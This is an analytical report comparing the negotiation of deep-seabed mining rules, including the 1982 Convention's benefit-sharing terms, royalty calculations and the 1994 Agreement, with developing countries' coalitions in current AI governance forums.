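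In the 1970s, metal exporters tried to limit seabed mining, while other developing countries hoped to share its profits. That disagreement has returned in a new form. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reports that some delegates doubted mining would bring the Authority much money and wondered whether it was "worth risking the incomes of land-based mining states." If the profits look small, other developing countries have less reason to disagree with the exporters.

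### Is it easier to block than to build?

The moratorium coalition has the easier task in one respect, because its members need to agree only that mining should not start yet. France and Tuvalu can support a ban while other governments want a pause until there are strong rules, and they don't have to decide who would receive the income from mining. The Group of 77 had to settle such questions to write a treaty.

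The Authority's procedures help too, because the Convention requires the Council to adopt mining rules by consensus, which lets a few determined members hold them up. Delay then costs the companies money or makes them spend less. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Sissel Eriksen, who chairs the Authority's legal and technical commission, told the Council in July 2026 that many contractors were exploring much less than they had planned because the rules were missing.

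But the coalition has not obtained a formal moratorium. The 46 states amount to just over a quarter of the Authority's membership. Vanuatu's proposal to examine whether governments know enough to decide on mining won praise from France, Germany and Brazil, among others, but did not reach consensus. Neither did a proposal to ask an international court for an opinion on mining outside the Convention. Turning the delay into a decision requires the same wide agreement as creating anything new.

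A coalition can also block rules more easily than it can block a mine. Under the 1994 Agreement, once the legal and technical commission recommends a mining application, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the Council's groups of members. The Authority has no control over a company that mines under an American permit. Members of the moratorium coalition have therefore begun to press their case outside the Authority. In November 2026 France, Tuvalu and Panama were pushing for a ban ahead of the COP31 climate summit in Turkey, according to MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026).

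The General Assembly's votes of 1969 and 1970 suggest otherwise. The moratorium, which asked states to refrain immediately from exploiting the deep seabed, drew far less support than the common heritage declaration, which left nearly everything for later. Governments seem to support a text most readily when it requires little of them, whether it blocks something or builds it. Agreement is hardest when particular members must give something up.

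### What AI coalitions have asked for and obtained

Developing countries have used several overlapping bodies to argue for a larger role in AI governance. They have asked mainly for access and a voice, and much less often for limits on what the leading companies build.

| Forum | What its members asked for | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China, at the UN | Help with skills, data and computing, and a say for every state | Resolutions on building capacity, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, but no guaranteed money |
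| BRICS | A central role for the UN and fewer competing initiatives | A joint statement in 2025, but no common rules |
| African Union | Investment, infrastructure and rules suited to African conditions | A continental strategy in 2024, which does not bind its members |
| New Delhi summit | Wider sharing of computing, models and benefits | A declaration, several voluntary platforms and limited company commitments |

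Both leading states have taken an interest in the Group's votes. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-sponsored resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese-sponsored one on capacity-building. Both resolutions supported helping developing countries with AI, but neither required anyone to pay for it.

The scientific panel is a more solid result. The vote on its forty members was 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to a South Centre policy brief by Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish, the members serve in a personal capacity for three years and have elected Maria Ressa of the Philippines and Yoshua Bengio of Canada to lead them. The panel can give small governments an assessment of AI's risks and benefits that they could not afford to produce. But it reviews existing research, so it cannot make a company open its models to inspection. The Global Dialogue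 lets governments discuss cooperation and share practices, but it cannot adopt binding rules.

Money has been harder to get. At the New Delhi summit the UN Secretary-General called for a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. The fund would depend on voluntary contributions. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, so the fund would equal about 1 per cent of that year's investment.

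The New Delhi summit, in February 2026, was the first in its series held in a developing country. By March, 92 countries had signed its declaration. The summit also produced a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources and a platform for copying successful uses of AI in other countries. Participating companies promised to help governments understand how people use AI and to test their systems better across languages and cultures. These promises are useful, particularly for speakers of languages that developers have neglected, but they do not include giving any country chips or computing time, and the companies report on them through an existing voluntary scheme.

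BRICS leaders used stronger language in 2025, when Brazil held the chair, warning that the growing number of governance initiatives could worsen existing inequalities and weaken multilateral cooperation. In *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*, Gillwald (2026) contrasts this with South Africa's experience the same year as chair of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and its main allies. South Africa wanted G20 ministers to adopt strong declarations on AI and data. Instead, it got statements issued in the chair's name, which kept few of the actions it had proposed. Gillwald, who founded an African research institute on digital policy, blames resistance from Western governments and the international agencies that advised them, which faced the threat of American funding cuts.

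BRICS could use stronger language partly because the United States was not taking part, but this also meant the United States had no need to respond to it.

The African Union has concentrated on its own members. Its AI strategy covers skills, infrastructure, industry partnerships, international cooperation and risk management. Okolo and Raji note that it gives more weight to environmental damage and threats to African values than European rules do, and they see it as possible groundwork for a binding regional agreement. By July 2025, thirteen African countries had national AI strategies or draft policies. The Union agreed on its strategy without needing concessions from the United States or China, but its members will need foreign chips and finance to carry out much of it.

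### China as partner and leading state

China supports the Group of 77 at the United Nations but does not consider itself a full member. Miles counted China with Algeria and Tanzania among the radicals in the 1975 seabed talks, when the country had no seabed mining industry to protect. China is now among the countries furthest ahead in exploring the seabed. At the Authority's July 2026 session, it argued against endlessly adding to the standards that must be ready before companies can apply to mine. South Africa, speaking for the African states, wanted standards on inspections and monitoring in place before the first application.

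China has moved much further in AI. It hosts the new cooperation organisation in Shanghai and has proposed a global governance initiative, and its companies give developing countries an alternative to American suppliers.

The difficulty arises when developing countries want something from all the leading states, including China. China has good reason to support demands for cheaper computing or an end to American chip controls. It has less reason to support inspections of leading developers, or a right for poorer countries to use the best closed models, because Chinese companies would have to comply too. If such a demand has to go through a caucus in which China has influence, the caucus may weaken it considerably. The Group could still bargain with China separately, as it did with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, but that is harder with a government whose money and votes it wants on other issues.

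### Cooperation issue by issue

Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, doubt that developing countries will soon form a "third pole" in AI governance. They divide these countries into four types by what each can do and what it wants. Most African Union members put development first. Southeast Asian countries try to balance outside rules against their own needs. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have enough resources to seek technological independence. Pacific and Caribbean states depend mostly on regional and international organisations for their rules. Cai and Guan place China outside the four types, as a big power competing with the United States and the European Union.

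The report forecasts loose cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. It was published for an AI conference in Shanghai, and its emphasis on providing capability over giving countries a say in making the rules suits China, which sells and gives away AI. But the forecast fits what these governments have done so far, and this kind of cooperation could bring some gains. Cai and Guan suggest that countries put clauses in their contracts with foreign suppliers that let them switch later. If many governments insisted on the same clause, suppliers would find it harder to refuse. This would not require a UN vote, and a government that did not care about the issue could stay out without harming the others.

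This approach gives up the trading of votes across many subjects that held the Group of 77 together. Chad had no nodules, no mining company and no coast, but it had a vote that others wanted. In a group formed to buy computing power, the members with large budgets matter most, and they can often get a good deal alone, as the Emirates already has. Poorer countries would need richer partners to include them for other reasons, such as regional ties or access to their data.

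Small countries have had more influence over seabed mining than Cai and Guan's scheme would suggest they could have over AI. Palau, Tuvalu and Vanuatu are among the leaders of the campaign for a pause, although Pacific states are in the group with the fewest AI resources. They have this influence because the Authority must adopt rules before opening the Area to mining, and its members decide on those rules together. AI developers do not have to wait for a decision by any body on which Vanuatu has a vote.

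## Sharing the benefits of seabed mining

The Group of 77 got detailed sharing rules into the 1982 Convention by staying united. Under these rules, developing countries were to get mining sites, a mining company, the technology to run it, protection for their metal exports and a share of the money. The 1994 Agreement removed or weakened many of these terms. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI* (2025) prints the deleted articles beside their replacements, so readers can still see how each would have worked.

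### Half of every site

The compromise over who could mine, called the parallel system, let both private companies and the Enterprise do so.

A company that wanted a contract had to propose an area large and rich enough for two mines. It divided the area into two halves of equal estimated value and gave the Authority its data on both, including maps, samples and the metal content of the nodules. The Authority then had 45 days to choose which half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company got the other half, so if it made one half poorer, it risked ending up with that one.

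The method works only if the chooser knows what each half contains. The Authority could ask an independent expert whether the company had handed over all the required data, but it had no survey of its own. A company could still divide the area to its advantage if it knew that one half was harder to mine for reasons the required data did not show.

Even so, the data were valuable because they gave the Enterprise a surveyed site for free. If the Enterprise did not want the site, a developing country could apply for it, either directly or through a company that it sponsored and controlled. The 1994 agreement kept this arrangement but added a time limit. If the Enterprise does not apply for a reserved site within about 15 years, the company that gave up the site may apply, as long as it offers the Enterprise a partnership.

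### Paying for the Enterprise

In a 1969 study, the UN Secretary-General suggested that an international mining agency might need around $100 million, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Legislative History of the “Enterprise” under the United Nations Convention* (2002). Seven years later, Kissinger estimated that a single mine would cost four to seven times as much.

The Convention obliged its parties to fund one mining operation for the Enterprise, from exploration to selling the metal. They would provide half the money as long-term, interest-free loans. The Enterprise would borrow the other half, and the parties would guarantee the debt. Each country's share of the loans and guarantees would depend on its share of the UN's regular budget.

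If the operation cost $1 billion, a country that paid 10 per cent of the UN budget would lend $50 million and guarantee another $50 million of debt, while a country that paid 0.01 per cent would lend $50,000 and guarantee another $50,000. The Enterprise had to repay its interest-bearing debts first, so governments would get their money back last. The Enterprise would also pay the Authority nothing for up to ten years after it began commercial production.

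The plan to fund the Enterprise depended on rich countries joining the treaty, because they would provide most of the money. If contributions fell short, the Assembly had to agree by consensus on how to fill the gap. The 1994 Agreement cancelled countries' obligation to contribute. The Authority's secretariat now performs the Enterprise's functions, and the Enterprise must carry out its first mining operations through joint ventures.

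### Technology on commercial terms

Even with money, the Enterprise might have found nobody willing to sell it equipment, so every contractor had to promise to make its mining technology available to it on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". This covered machinery, manuals, designs, training and technical advice. Developing countries had won the Enterprise a right to buy this technology, but only if it could not find something equally good on the open market. If the parties disagreed about the price, the dispute went to binding arbitration.

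The rule was strictest for equipment that belonged to another firm. A contractor could use another firm's pump that was not for sale on the open market only if that firm promised in writing to license it to the Enterprise too. A developing country that mined the reserved half of a site could claim the same help, unless the Enterprise had already asked that contractor for its technology. The duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

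American officials reasonably objected to the compulsory sale of private technology, because a company has less reason to develop a better machine if it must license the design to a competitor. The requirement covered only technology that the Enterprise could not buy on the open market, which limited the burden for ordinary equipment but not for real inventions. The Group of 77 also had a good argument, because a parallel system in which only one side could mine would have given the other side little more than a map of deposits it could not use. Since 1994 the Enterprise has had to get technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and governments have promised only to help it seek reasonable terms.

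### The limit on nickel

Metal exporters in the Group obtained a limit on seabed production, which the Convention measured in tonnes of nickel. The limit would apply for up to 25 years, starting five years before the first mine was due to open. Seabed miners could produce an amount equal to all the growth in world nickel consumption over those first five years, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that.

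Suppose the world used 800,000 tonnes of nickel a year at the start and consumption grew by 3 per cent a year. Five years of growth would add about 127,400 tonnes. By the tenth year of mining, consumption would have grown by another 319,000 tonnes, of which seabed miners could supply 191,400. The ceiling for that year would be the sum of 127,400 and 191,400, or 318,800 tonnes. The Enterprise had a reserved quota of 38,000 tonnes, and no operation could produce more than 46,500, so there would be room for six other mines of the largest size, compared with two in the first year of mining.

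The ceiling let mines on land keep all their existing sales and 40 per cent of later growth. This helped rich exporters such as Canada as much as poor ones. It also protected some metals better than others, because seabed miners could produce as much copper and cobalt as they would recover along with their permitted nickel. No separate limit protected Zaire's cobalt exports. Fewer seabed mines meant less income for the Authority, so the exporters gained partly at the expense of developing countries that did not export these metals.

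### What a mine would have paid

Annex III, Article 13 set the payments. A company paid $500,000 to have its application processed, and the Authority refunded whatever it did not spend. The company owed $1 million a year from the day the contract took effect. Once commercial production began, it chose between two ways of paying, with $1 million a year as the minimum.

It could pay a production charge alone: 5 per cent of the market value of its metals for ten years, then 12 per cent. Or it could pay a smaller charge, starting at 2 per cent and usually rising to 4, together with a share of its profit from mining. That share grew with the company's return on what it had invested in mining:

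| Part of the profit that represents a return of | Authority's share before the company recovers its development costs | Authority's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 per cent | 35 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 10 to 20 per cent | 42.5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Over 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 70 per cent |

The company counted as having recovered its development costs only once it had also earned 10 per cent interest on them.

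A hypothetical mine sells $500 million of metal a year and spends $250 million a year on operations, not counting payments to the Authority. Its owner spent $1 billion on development, with $400 million going to the mining itself and the rest mainly to ships and a processing plant. The owner deducts $100 million of that $1 billion each year for ten years.

If the owner chooses the mixed system, its payment in the fifth year works out like this:

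1. The production charge is 2 per cent of $500 million, or $10 million.
2. Profit is $500 million minus operations ($250 million), the charge ($10 million) and the instalment ($100 million), which leaves $140 million.
3. Mining took 40 per cent of the development costs, so 40 per cent of the profit counts. That is $56 million, a return of 14 per cent on $400 million.
4. The Authority takes 35 per cent of the first $40 million ($14 million) and 42.5 per cent of the other $16 million ($6.8 million).
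5. With the charge, the owner pays $30.8 million.

The same calculation for other years and other metal prices gives these payments, in millions of dollars:

| | Charge only | Charge and profit share |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5, low prices (sales of 350) | 17.5 | 7.0 |
| Year 5, sales of 500 | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Year 5, high prices (sales of 700) | 35.0 | 72.2 |
| Year 15, sales of 500 | 60.0 | 64.4 |

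By the fifteenth year the Authority would receive about a quarter of what the mine earned after operating costs, whichever system the owner had chosen. The owner would still owe tax at home.

### How delegates agreed on the payments

Roger Fisher and William Ury describe the talks in *Getting to Yes*, their 1981 handbook on negotiation. India, speaking for developing countries, initially proposed an upfront fee of $60 million for each site, and the United States proposed none. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer model of a typical nodule mine that could estimate how any payment scheme would affect a company's return. The Indian delegate learned from it that a fee of that size, due about five years before the mine earned anything, would make mining practically impossible. The Americans, who had relied largely on the companies for information,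 learned that a mine could afford some upfront fee. Both sides changed their positions.

Much of the harm from the Indian fee came from its timing. A company that needs a return of 18 per cent a year has to earn about $137 million five years later to justify paying $60 million now. A royalty totalling the same amount, paid out of sales, would burden the mine far less.

Tommy Koh, who chaired the group on financial terms, records that he began the talks with a plenary of about 140 delegations, narrowed them to some 30 experts, and finished with four negotiators. Three of the four, from Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan, represented the Group of 77, and the fourth was American. The other industrial states had no negotiator at that last stage.

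Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examined four negotiations in which analysts had used such models. He knew this one well, having co-written a 1979 paper on a Norwegian proposal for the payments. He found that models could help negotiators understand the problem and find terms that suited both sides, as long as people saw the models as independent and credible. They also let a delegate change position without giving in to an opponent. This must have helped delegates from the Group of 77, who had to defend any change before a caucus of more than a hundred governments.

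*The computer as mediator* acknowledges that models may be irrelevant where basic values or ideologies clash. The MIT model could show how a 5 per cent charge would affect a company's return, but it could not help delegates decide whether mankind's minerals should belong to a private company once it had collected them, or whether the Authority should be able to make a firm sell its designs.

The political scientists Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note that Sebenius, in his 1984 study of the financial terms, considered how the parties differed in their probability estimates and in how much risk they would bear. When forecasts differ, each side can accept terms that would benefit it if its own forecast is right.

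Suppose the company in the invented mine example expects prices to be low in four years out of five and high in the other. It would then expect to pay an average of $21 million a year under the charge alone and $20 million under the mixed system. Developing countries expect high prices in three years out of five, so they expect to receive an average of $28 million a year from the charge alone and $46 million from the mixed system. Both sides therefore prefer the mixed system, though they disagree about what the mine will earn.

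Different attitudes to risk can help in the same way, even when both sides have the same forecast. A company with a single mine and heavy debts may accept higher average payments if it owes little in years when it loses money. The Authority would divide its income among well over a hundred countries, so each would lose little in a bad year.

Such a deal has a weakness: the optimistic side gives up present benefits for future ones. Developing countries accepted payments from later sales partly because they believed the forecasts of great mineral wealth. If they had thought the nodules were nearly worthless, they would have had more reason to ask for immediate benefits.

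### What has arrived

No contractor has owed the Authority a royalty, because nobody has mined the Area commercially. Developing countries have received only what contractors must provide to them before mining begins.

Sites reserved for developing countries are one such benefit, and companies are exploring several of them. Nauru and Tonga sponsor subsidiaries of The Metals Company on reserved sites, a role these small states could hardly have obtained otherwise. China Minmetals, a Chinese state company, also holds a reserved site, because China counts as a developing country under these rules. Reserving sites in this way has therefore not ensured that they go to countries without their own technology.

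Training is another benefit. Contractors must draw up practical programmes for the Authority's staff and people from developing countries, who may take part in all the work the contract covers. Scientists and engineers have gained places on survey ships and in laboratories this way. They keep their skills even if mining never starts, but the programmes reach individuals and bring no money to governments.

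So far, member states, including the poorest, have contributed to the Authority's running costs instead of receiving money from it. The 1982 terms would have changed that by charging each contractor $1 million a year from the start of its contract, but the 1994 Agreement delayed the annual fee until commercial production. Under the 1982 terms, holders of the 19 nodule contracts now in force would owe a total of $19 million a year. Some companies would probably have held fewer contracts or given them up, but even half that sum would have paid for much of the Authority's work.

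### The Common Heritage Fund

The Authority has not decided how it would share royalties. In July 2025 its Assembly asked the secretariat to develop the idea of a Common Heritage Fund as "one of the possible ways". In *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, Charles Cooper, an independent consultant, proposes a trust account inside the Authority that would make grants, either alongside direct payments to governments or in place of them.

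Most countries would draw on the fund through a window for equitable distribution. Each eligible country would have an allowance, larger for countries that are populous, poor or vulnerable to shocks. The formula uses a geometric mean, which favours small countries. A country with a hundred times as many people as another, but equally poor and vulnerable, would have an allowance only ten times as large. Another window would pay for joint training and research centres.

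The allowance would cap what a country could receive, and its government would have to submit an acceptable proposal to get any of it. Cooper suggests grants of up to $15,000 to help with applications and a 120-day target for decisions. Requiring proposals would give the Authority some control over how governments used the money, but it would also favour ministries that are good at writing them, which the poorest countries often lack.

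Governments could also use the fund for another kind of payment under the Convention. A coastal state that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles must share some of the proceeds through the Authority. Negotiators agreed to this in exchange for recognising such wide shelves, which many states had wanted to include in the common heritage.

### What each country might receive

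Greenpeace International, which supports a moratorium on mining, commissioned estimates of what the Authority's members would receive and published them in February 2026. In *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet assume that six nodule mines open in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, three in 2028 and three in 2031. Each company would pay the Authority 2 per cent of the value of its metals for five years and 6 per cent afterwards. The Authority would keep $13 million a year for administration and set aside a quarter of its royalties to compensate countries that mine the same metals on land. It would divide the rest among its members using a formula from a 2025 report to its Finance Committee.

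The results, in millions of 2018 dollars a year, are these:

| | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of metal from all mines | 5,550 | 12,600 | 16,050 |
| Royalties to the Authority | 111 | 504 | 963 |
| Left to share among members | 70 | 365 | 709 |
| Brazil | 2.3 | 12.2 | 23.6 |
| Nigeria | 1.9 | 9.9 | 19.2 |
| Average African country | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Average Pacific island state | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

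Even in the best period, Zambia would receive the equivalent of 0.014 per cent of its current national income, and Brazil about 11 cents per person. The report contrasts the $11,000 a year that the Marshall Islands would get in the first, leanest years of mining with the $31 million a year it has earned from selling access to its tuna. In the best years, tuna would still bring in almost 280 times as much as mining.

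These figures are illustrations, and some of the assumptions are generous. The Authority will not resume negotiating its mining rules until March 2027, so three mines under its contracts in 2028 look very unlikely. The calculation also deducts nothing for the Enterprise, which could claim some of the money before members do. But the table leaves out the compensation fund, so a copper exporter such as Zambia might receive more than its row shows, though only to make up for losses.

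The International Seabed Authority's *Briefing Note for the open-ended informal working group of the Council* (2019) considered the same royalty of 2 and then 6 per cent but gave the company only 56 per cent, with the other 44 per cent going to the Authority, the sponsoring state and an environmental fund. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, by contrast, calculate that companies would keep 98 per cent at first and 94 per cent later.

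Most of the gap seems to arise because the two sets of percentages are shares of different amounts. Greenpeace's are shares of all sales, before the company has paid for ships, fuel and processing. The Authority's seem to be shares of what remains after costs. Suppose a mine sells $1,000 million of metal and has costs of $700 million, leaving $300 million. The 6 per cent royalty takes $60 million and the environmental fund another $10 million. If the sponsoring state taxes the remaining $230 million at 25 per cent, the rate the Authority's model assumes, it gets $57.5 million and the company keeps $172.5 million. That is 57.5 per cent of the amount left after costs. The company also received 94 per cent of sales after paying the royalty, so both descriptions can be accurate.

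In this example the sponsoring state collects almost as much as the Authority, which would share its $60 million among about 170 members. A developing country can therefore gain far more by sponsoring a mine than through benefit-sharing, if it charges that much tax. But a mining company has an incentive to choose a sponsor that charges less.

The briefing note also shows that the Authority has little freedom to raise its royalty rate. It treats a mine as commercially viable only if the company can expect a return of 17 to 18 per cent a year. An 8 per cent royalty in the later years would leave the company near the bottom of that range, and the note warns that this might discourage investors. The 1994 Agreement also requires payments to stay within the range of those for mines on land. The 1982 terms would have taken 5 per cent of sales at first, and 12 per cent later, from a company that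 chose to pay only the production charge.

Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet object more to the order of payment than to the formula. Money goes to administration, the Enterprise and compensation before it reaches members, and no rule guarantees anyone a minimum. They argue that training and research grants may become the main benefit because there is too little cash to share. Their conclusion that this supports a moratorium is less convincing, since a country that cared only about revenue would prefer a small payment to none. The case for a moratorium depends on whether such small sums justify the environmental risk.

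### Percentages and fixed payments

A right to a percentage of sales yields no money until an industry exists and pays. In 1982 a delegate could calculate that 5 per cent of a mine's $500 million annual sales would be $25 million a year. But at 5 per cent interest, $25 million paid 45 years later was worth less than $3 million at the time of signing, and negotiating a higher rate would not have brought the payment forward.

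Developing countries could have put more of their bargaining effort into benefits that fell due early. Large early payments such as the $60 million fee, however, may ensure that nobody opens a mine, because they are due before it has earned anything. Companies that were still exploring could afford smaller obligations, such as survey data, training and the $1 million annual fee, but these could never have brought in the sums that delegates hoped for from a successful industry. A sensible agreement would therefore have included both small early obligations and larger payments from successful mines.

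Royalties also depend on when the obligation to pay begins. The Convention defines commercial production as beginning when a company engages in sustained, large-scale recovery, excluding equipment tests. The briefing note raises the possibility that companies could manipulate this definition, for example by describing their early output as a test so that they pay later.

Finally, an industry can operate without paying royalties. If The Metals Company opens the first mine under an American permit, it will sell metal from the Area with no contract obliging it to pay royalties to the Authority. AI companies already have large sales, so developing countries that won a share of AI revenue would not have to wait for an industry to develop, but they would still need a way to make the companies pay.

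## When powerful states reject the agreement

The American permit that The Metals Company wants depends on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which Congress passed in June 1980, while delegates were still negotiating the Convention. Other industrial states soon passed similar laws, and they and the United States then agreed to respect one another's claims. These states had begun to build an alternative by the time the conference adopted a text they disliked.

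### National laws and mutual recognition

Under the 1980 Act, an American company must apply to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for a ten-year licence to explore the seabed and a twenty-year permit to mine it. *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* (Groves, 2012) gives the main conditions: the company must have enough money for the work, and each licence or permit requires an environmental impact assessment. Congress claimed no sovereignty over the seabed and treated mining as a freedom of the high seas, open to any state that shows reasonable regard for others. Groves wrote for the Heritage Foundation, so the paper puts the American case at its strongest.

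Congress meant the law as a stopgap. It barred commercial mining before 1988, which gave the conference time to finish, and it taxed future miners so that the United States could contribute to revenue-sharing under a treaty. The tax was 3.75 per cent of one-fifth of the metal's value, or 0.75 per cent of the full value. A mine selling $500 million of metal a year would have paid $3.75 million, compared with $25 million under the simplest charge in the 1982 text. The tax lapsed in 1990 before anyone had paid it.

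West Germany passed its own law in 1980, Britain and France in 1981, and the Soviet Union and Japan in 1982. The American Act allowed NOAA to designate a country with a compatible law as a "reciprocating state", and the United States and that country would then honour each other's licences. In September 1982 the United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed to exchange the coordinates of their companies' claims and to send disputes over overlaps to binding arbitration. The following year the American consortia settled their overlapping claims with a French group.

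Eight governments went further in August 1984 with the Provisional Understanding Regarding Deep Seabed Matters, as Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands joined the original four. Molitor (1987), in *The Provisional Understanding Regarding Deep Seabed Matters*, calls the text, which is less than six pages long, a "nonpoaching" agreement. Each government promised not to mine, or let its companies mine, where another party had a claim. They also agreed to notify one another of applications, consult about conflicts and keep the coordinates confidential. A party could leave with 180 days' notice. The agreement created no international body and did not require miners to provide developing countries with sites or technology.

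The Group of 77 called the eight governments' arrangement "wholly illegal". Molitor thought it probably legal, because the governments claimed no ownership of the seabed and no exclusive rights against the rest of the world. But this meant that a company had only a promise from eight governments and no protection against miners from other countries, so Molitor expected Western banks to refuse to lend.

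The governments later closed much of that gap. In 1987 the United States and several allies exchanged lists of recognised sites with the Soviet Union, which Broadus and Hoagland had seen as the most likely rival. Two agreements in 1991 brought in China and a consortium of Eastern European states. By then the United States had promises from nearly every government with a claim in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. According to Groves, up to 2012 neither the Authority nor any state had licensed a site that overlapped claims American companies still held.

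But nobody tested these promises by opening a mine. In 1992 the consortium led by Kennecott, one of four with American licences, concluded that it could not justify investing further in nodules, and it later gave up its site. The small-group route had become fairly secure, but low metal prices kept companies from using it.

Some governments, including France and Japan, signed the Convention and also joined the 1984 understanding. In 1987 the commission preparing the Authority registered claims from France, Japan, the Soviet Union and India. France and Japan could therefore wait to see which system survived, and they depended less on either one.

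### Reagan's objections

In January 1982 the United States returned to the conference after a ten-month review. Reagan (1982), in *Statement on United States Participation in the Third United Nations Conference*, promised to support ratification if the mining rules met six objectives:

1. They would not deter companies from developing seabed minerals.
2. Present and future miners would have assured access, and the Enterprise would have no monopoly.
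3. Voting power would fairly reflect countries' interests and financial contributions.
4. No amendment would take effect without the approval of the participating states, including the US Senate.
5. The treaty would set no other undesirable precedents for international organisations.
6. The Senate would be likely to approve it, which ruled out the compulsory transfer of private technology and money for national liberation movements.

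That summer, Reagan (1982), in *Statement on United States Actions Concerning the Conference*, declared the adopted text inadequate. He complained that it would still deter mining, that its decision-making did not protect American interests, and that amendments could bind the United States without its consent. He also objected to compulsory technology transfer, the possibility that liberation movements would share the benefits, and the lack of assured access for future miners. He praised the navigation rules and admitted that world demand did not yet justify seabed mining, so refusing to sign cost American companies no immediate income.

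Reagan also pointed out that the states that had voted no or abstained produced more than 60 per cent of the world's output and paid more than 60 per cent of the UN's contributions. The scale used for those contributions was also to set each country's share of the Enterprise's funding.

Molitor argues that the rules the United States objected to would rarely have hurt American companies. The limit on production was so high that demand for metals would probably have kept output below it. The Enterprise could probably have bought its technology on the open market, so companies would rarely have been forced to sell it theirs, and a qualified applicant was almost certain to get a contract. Leigh Ratiner, who had negotiated for Kissinger and later took part in Reagan's review, thought the administration wanted a world in which American policies "would simply be enunciated rather than sold to others".

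The rule on amendments was harder to defend. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the whole system. If the conference had not reached agreement after five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt and ratify changes that bound the rest. Developing countries made up about three-quarters of the UN's members, so a mining state that joined the treaty could later have been bound by terms it had not accepted.

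Molitor also reports that American officials worried about the precedent that accepting Part XI would set, because they thought it would strengthen the Group of 77's campaign for a New International Economic Order. Changing the production formula could not have met that objection.

### What the 1994 Agreement changed

When the Secretary-General began informal talks in 1990, the industrial states were still outside the Convention, but it was gaining ratifications. The sixtieth came in November 1993, which meant the Convention would enter into force a year later. Nearly all the ratifying countries were developing ones. Industrial states would soon face an Authority operating under the unrevised text, and the countries that had ratified would have to pay for it themselves.

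The General Assembly adopted the 1994 Agreement by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Its drafters called it an agreement on implementing Part XI, though it overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. A state that ratifies the Convention now accepts both together. Read against the Authority's consolidated text, the changes are these:

| Subject | What happened in 1994 | Result |
|---|---|---|
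| Common heritage and the ban on claims | No change | Kept |
| The Authority | Same main bodies, growing only as work requires | Kept, but smaller |
| Reserved sites | Companies still offer half, with a time limit on the Enterprise's claim | Kept |
| The Enterprise | No compulsory funding, and a start through joint ventures | Weakened |
| Technology transfer | Purchase on the market, with a promise of cooperation | Compulsory sale dropped |
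| Production limits | No ceiling, but a ban on most subsidies | Dropped |
| Help for countries that mine the same metals on land | A fund from the Authority's surplus income | Weakened |
| Council voting | Groups of members can block decisions | Rewritten |
| Review conference | No special conference or majority amendment | Dropped |
| Fees | A lower application fee, and no annual fee before commercial production | Weakened |

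Metal exporters lost the limit on seabed output but gained some protection from the subsidy ban. Without the ban, a government that wanted a secure supply of nickel could pay its company to mine the seabed at a loss, and copper and cobalt exporters would have to compete with the company's prices. World trade rules now apply to minerals from the Area as they do to minerals from land.

The new voting rules changed the balance of power most. Large consumers, large investors and major exporters each have four of the Council's 36 seats. Three members of any one of these groups can block a decision of substance even if the other 33 support it. Developing countries among the remaining members also gained a veto as a fourth group. The country with the largest economy when the Convention entered into force may claim a consumer seat, a rule that could only apply to the United States.

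The Assembly, where each member has one vote, lost power to the Council. It must now work with the Council on general policy and base its budget and financial decisions on the Council's recommendations. The five largest contributors also have seats on a finance committee as long as the Authority depends on members' contributions.

These changes addressed Reagan's complaints almost point by point, sometimes without changing the wording he objected to. The clause that might let liberation movements share in the benefits remains, for example, but the Council must agree on the sharing rules by consensus, so the United States could have used its seat to block such payments. It could have blocked amendments to Part XI in the same way.

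### Defeat or the price of membership

Developing countries lost most of the terms that would have forced rich countries to give them something. The Enterprise lost its funding, mineral exporters lost the ceiling on seabed production, and the majority lost its power to change the rules. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement but never ratified it or the Convention. On this reading, the Group of 77 made concessions to secure American membership and did not get it. Two of the consortia with American licences complained that the changes were too small to attract private investment, and gave up their sites in the late 1990s.

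On the other reading, the Group made concessions to gain the membership of the industrial states as a whole, and it succeeded. The Agreement could not fully enter into force until at least seven of the states that had pioneered seabed mining had accepted it, including five developed states. Germany, Italy, Japan, France, the Netherlands and Britain had all joined by the end of 1997, and Belgium followed in 1998. Without the industrial states, the Authority would have had a few dozen members, little money and hardly anyone to license, and the common heritage principle would have bound only countries that could not mine.

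Much of what the Group gave up had already lost its value. Metal prices had been weak for years, nobody expected a mine soon, and the promise to fund the Enterprise's first mine was worth little if that mine would never open. The end of the Cold War also weakened the case for the 1982 text. The Soviet bloc and its model of state-run industry had collapsed, and many developing countries were selling state companies and seeking foreign investment. The Agreement's preamble lists market-oriented approaches among the reasons for the change. It is therefore hard to say how much American refusal achieved by itself. The United States held out for twelve years while the disputed asset lost value, and it would have got better terms even without an alternative agreement.

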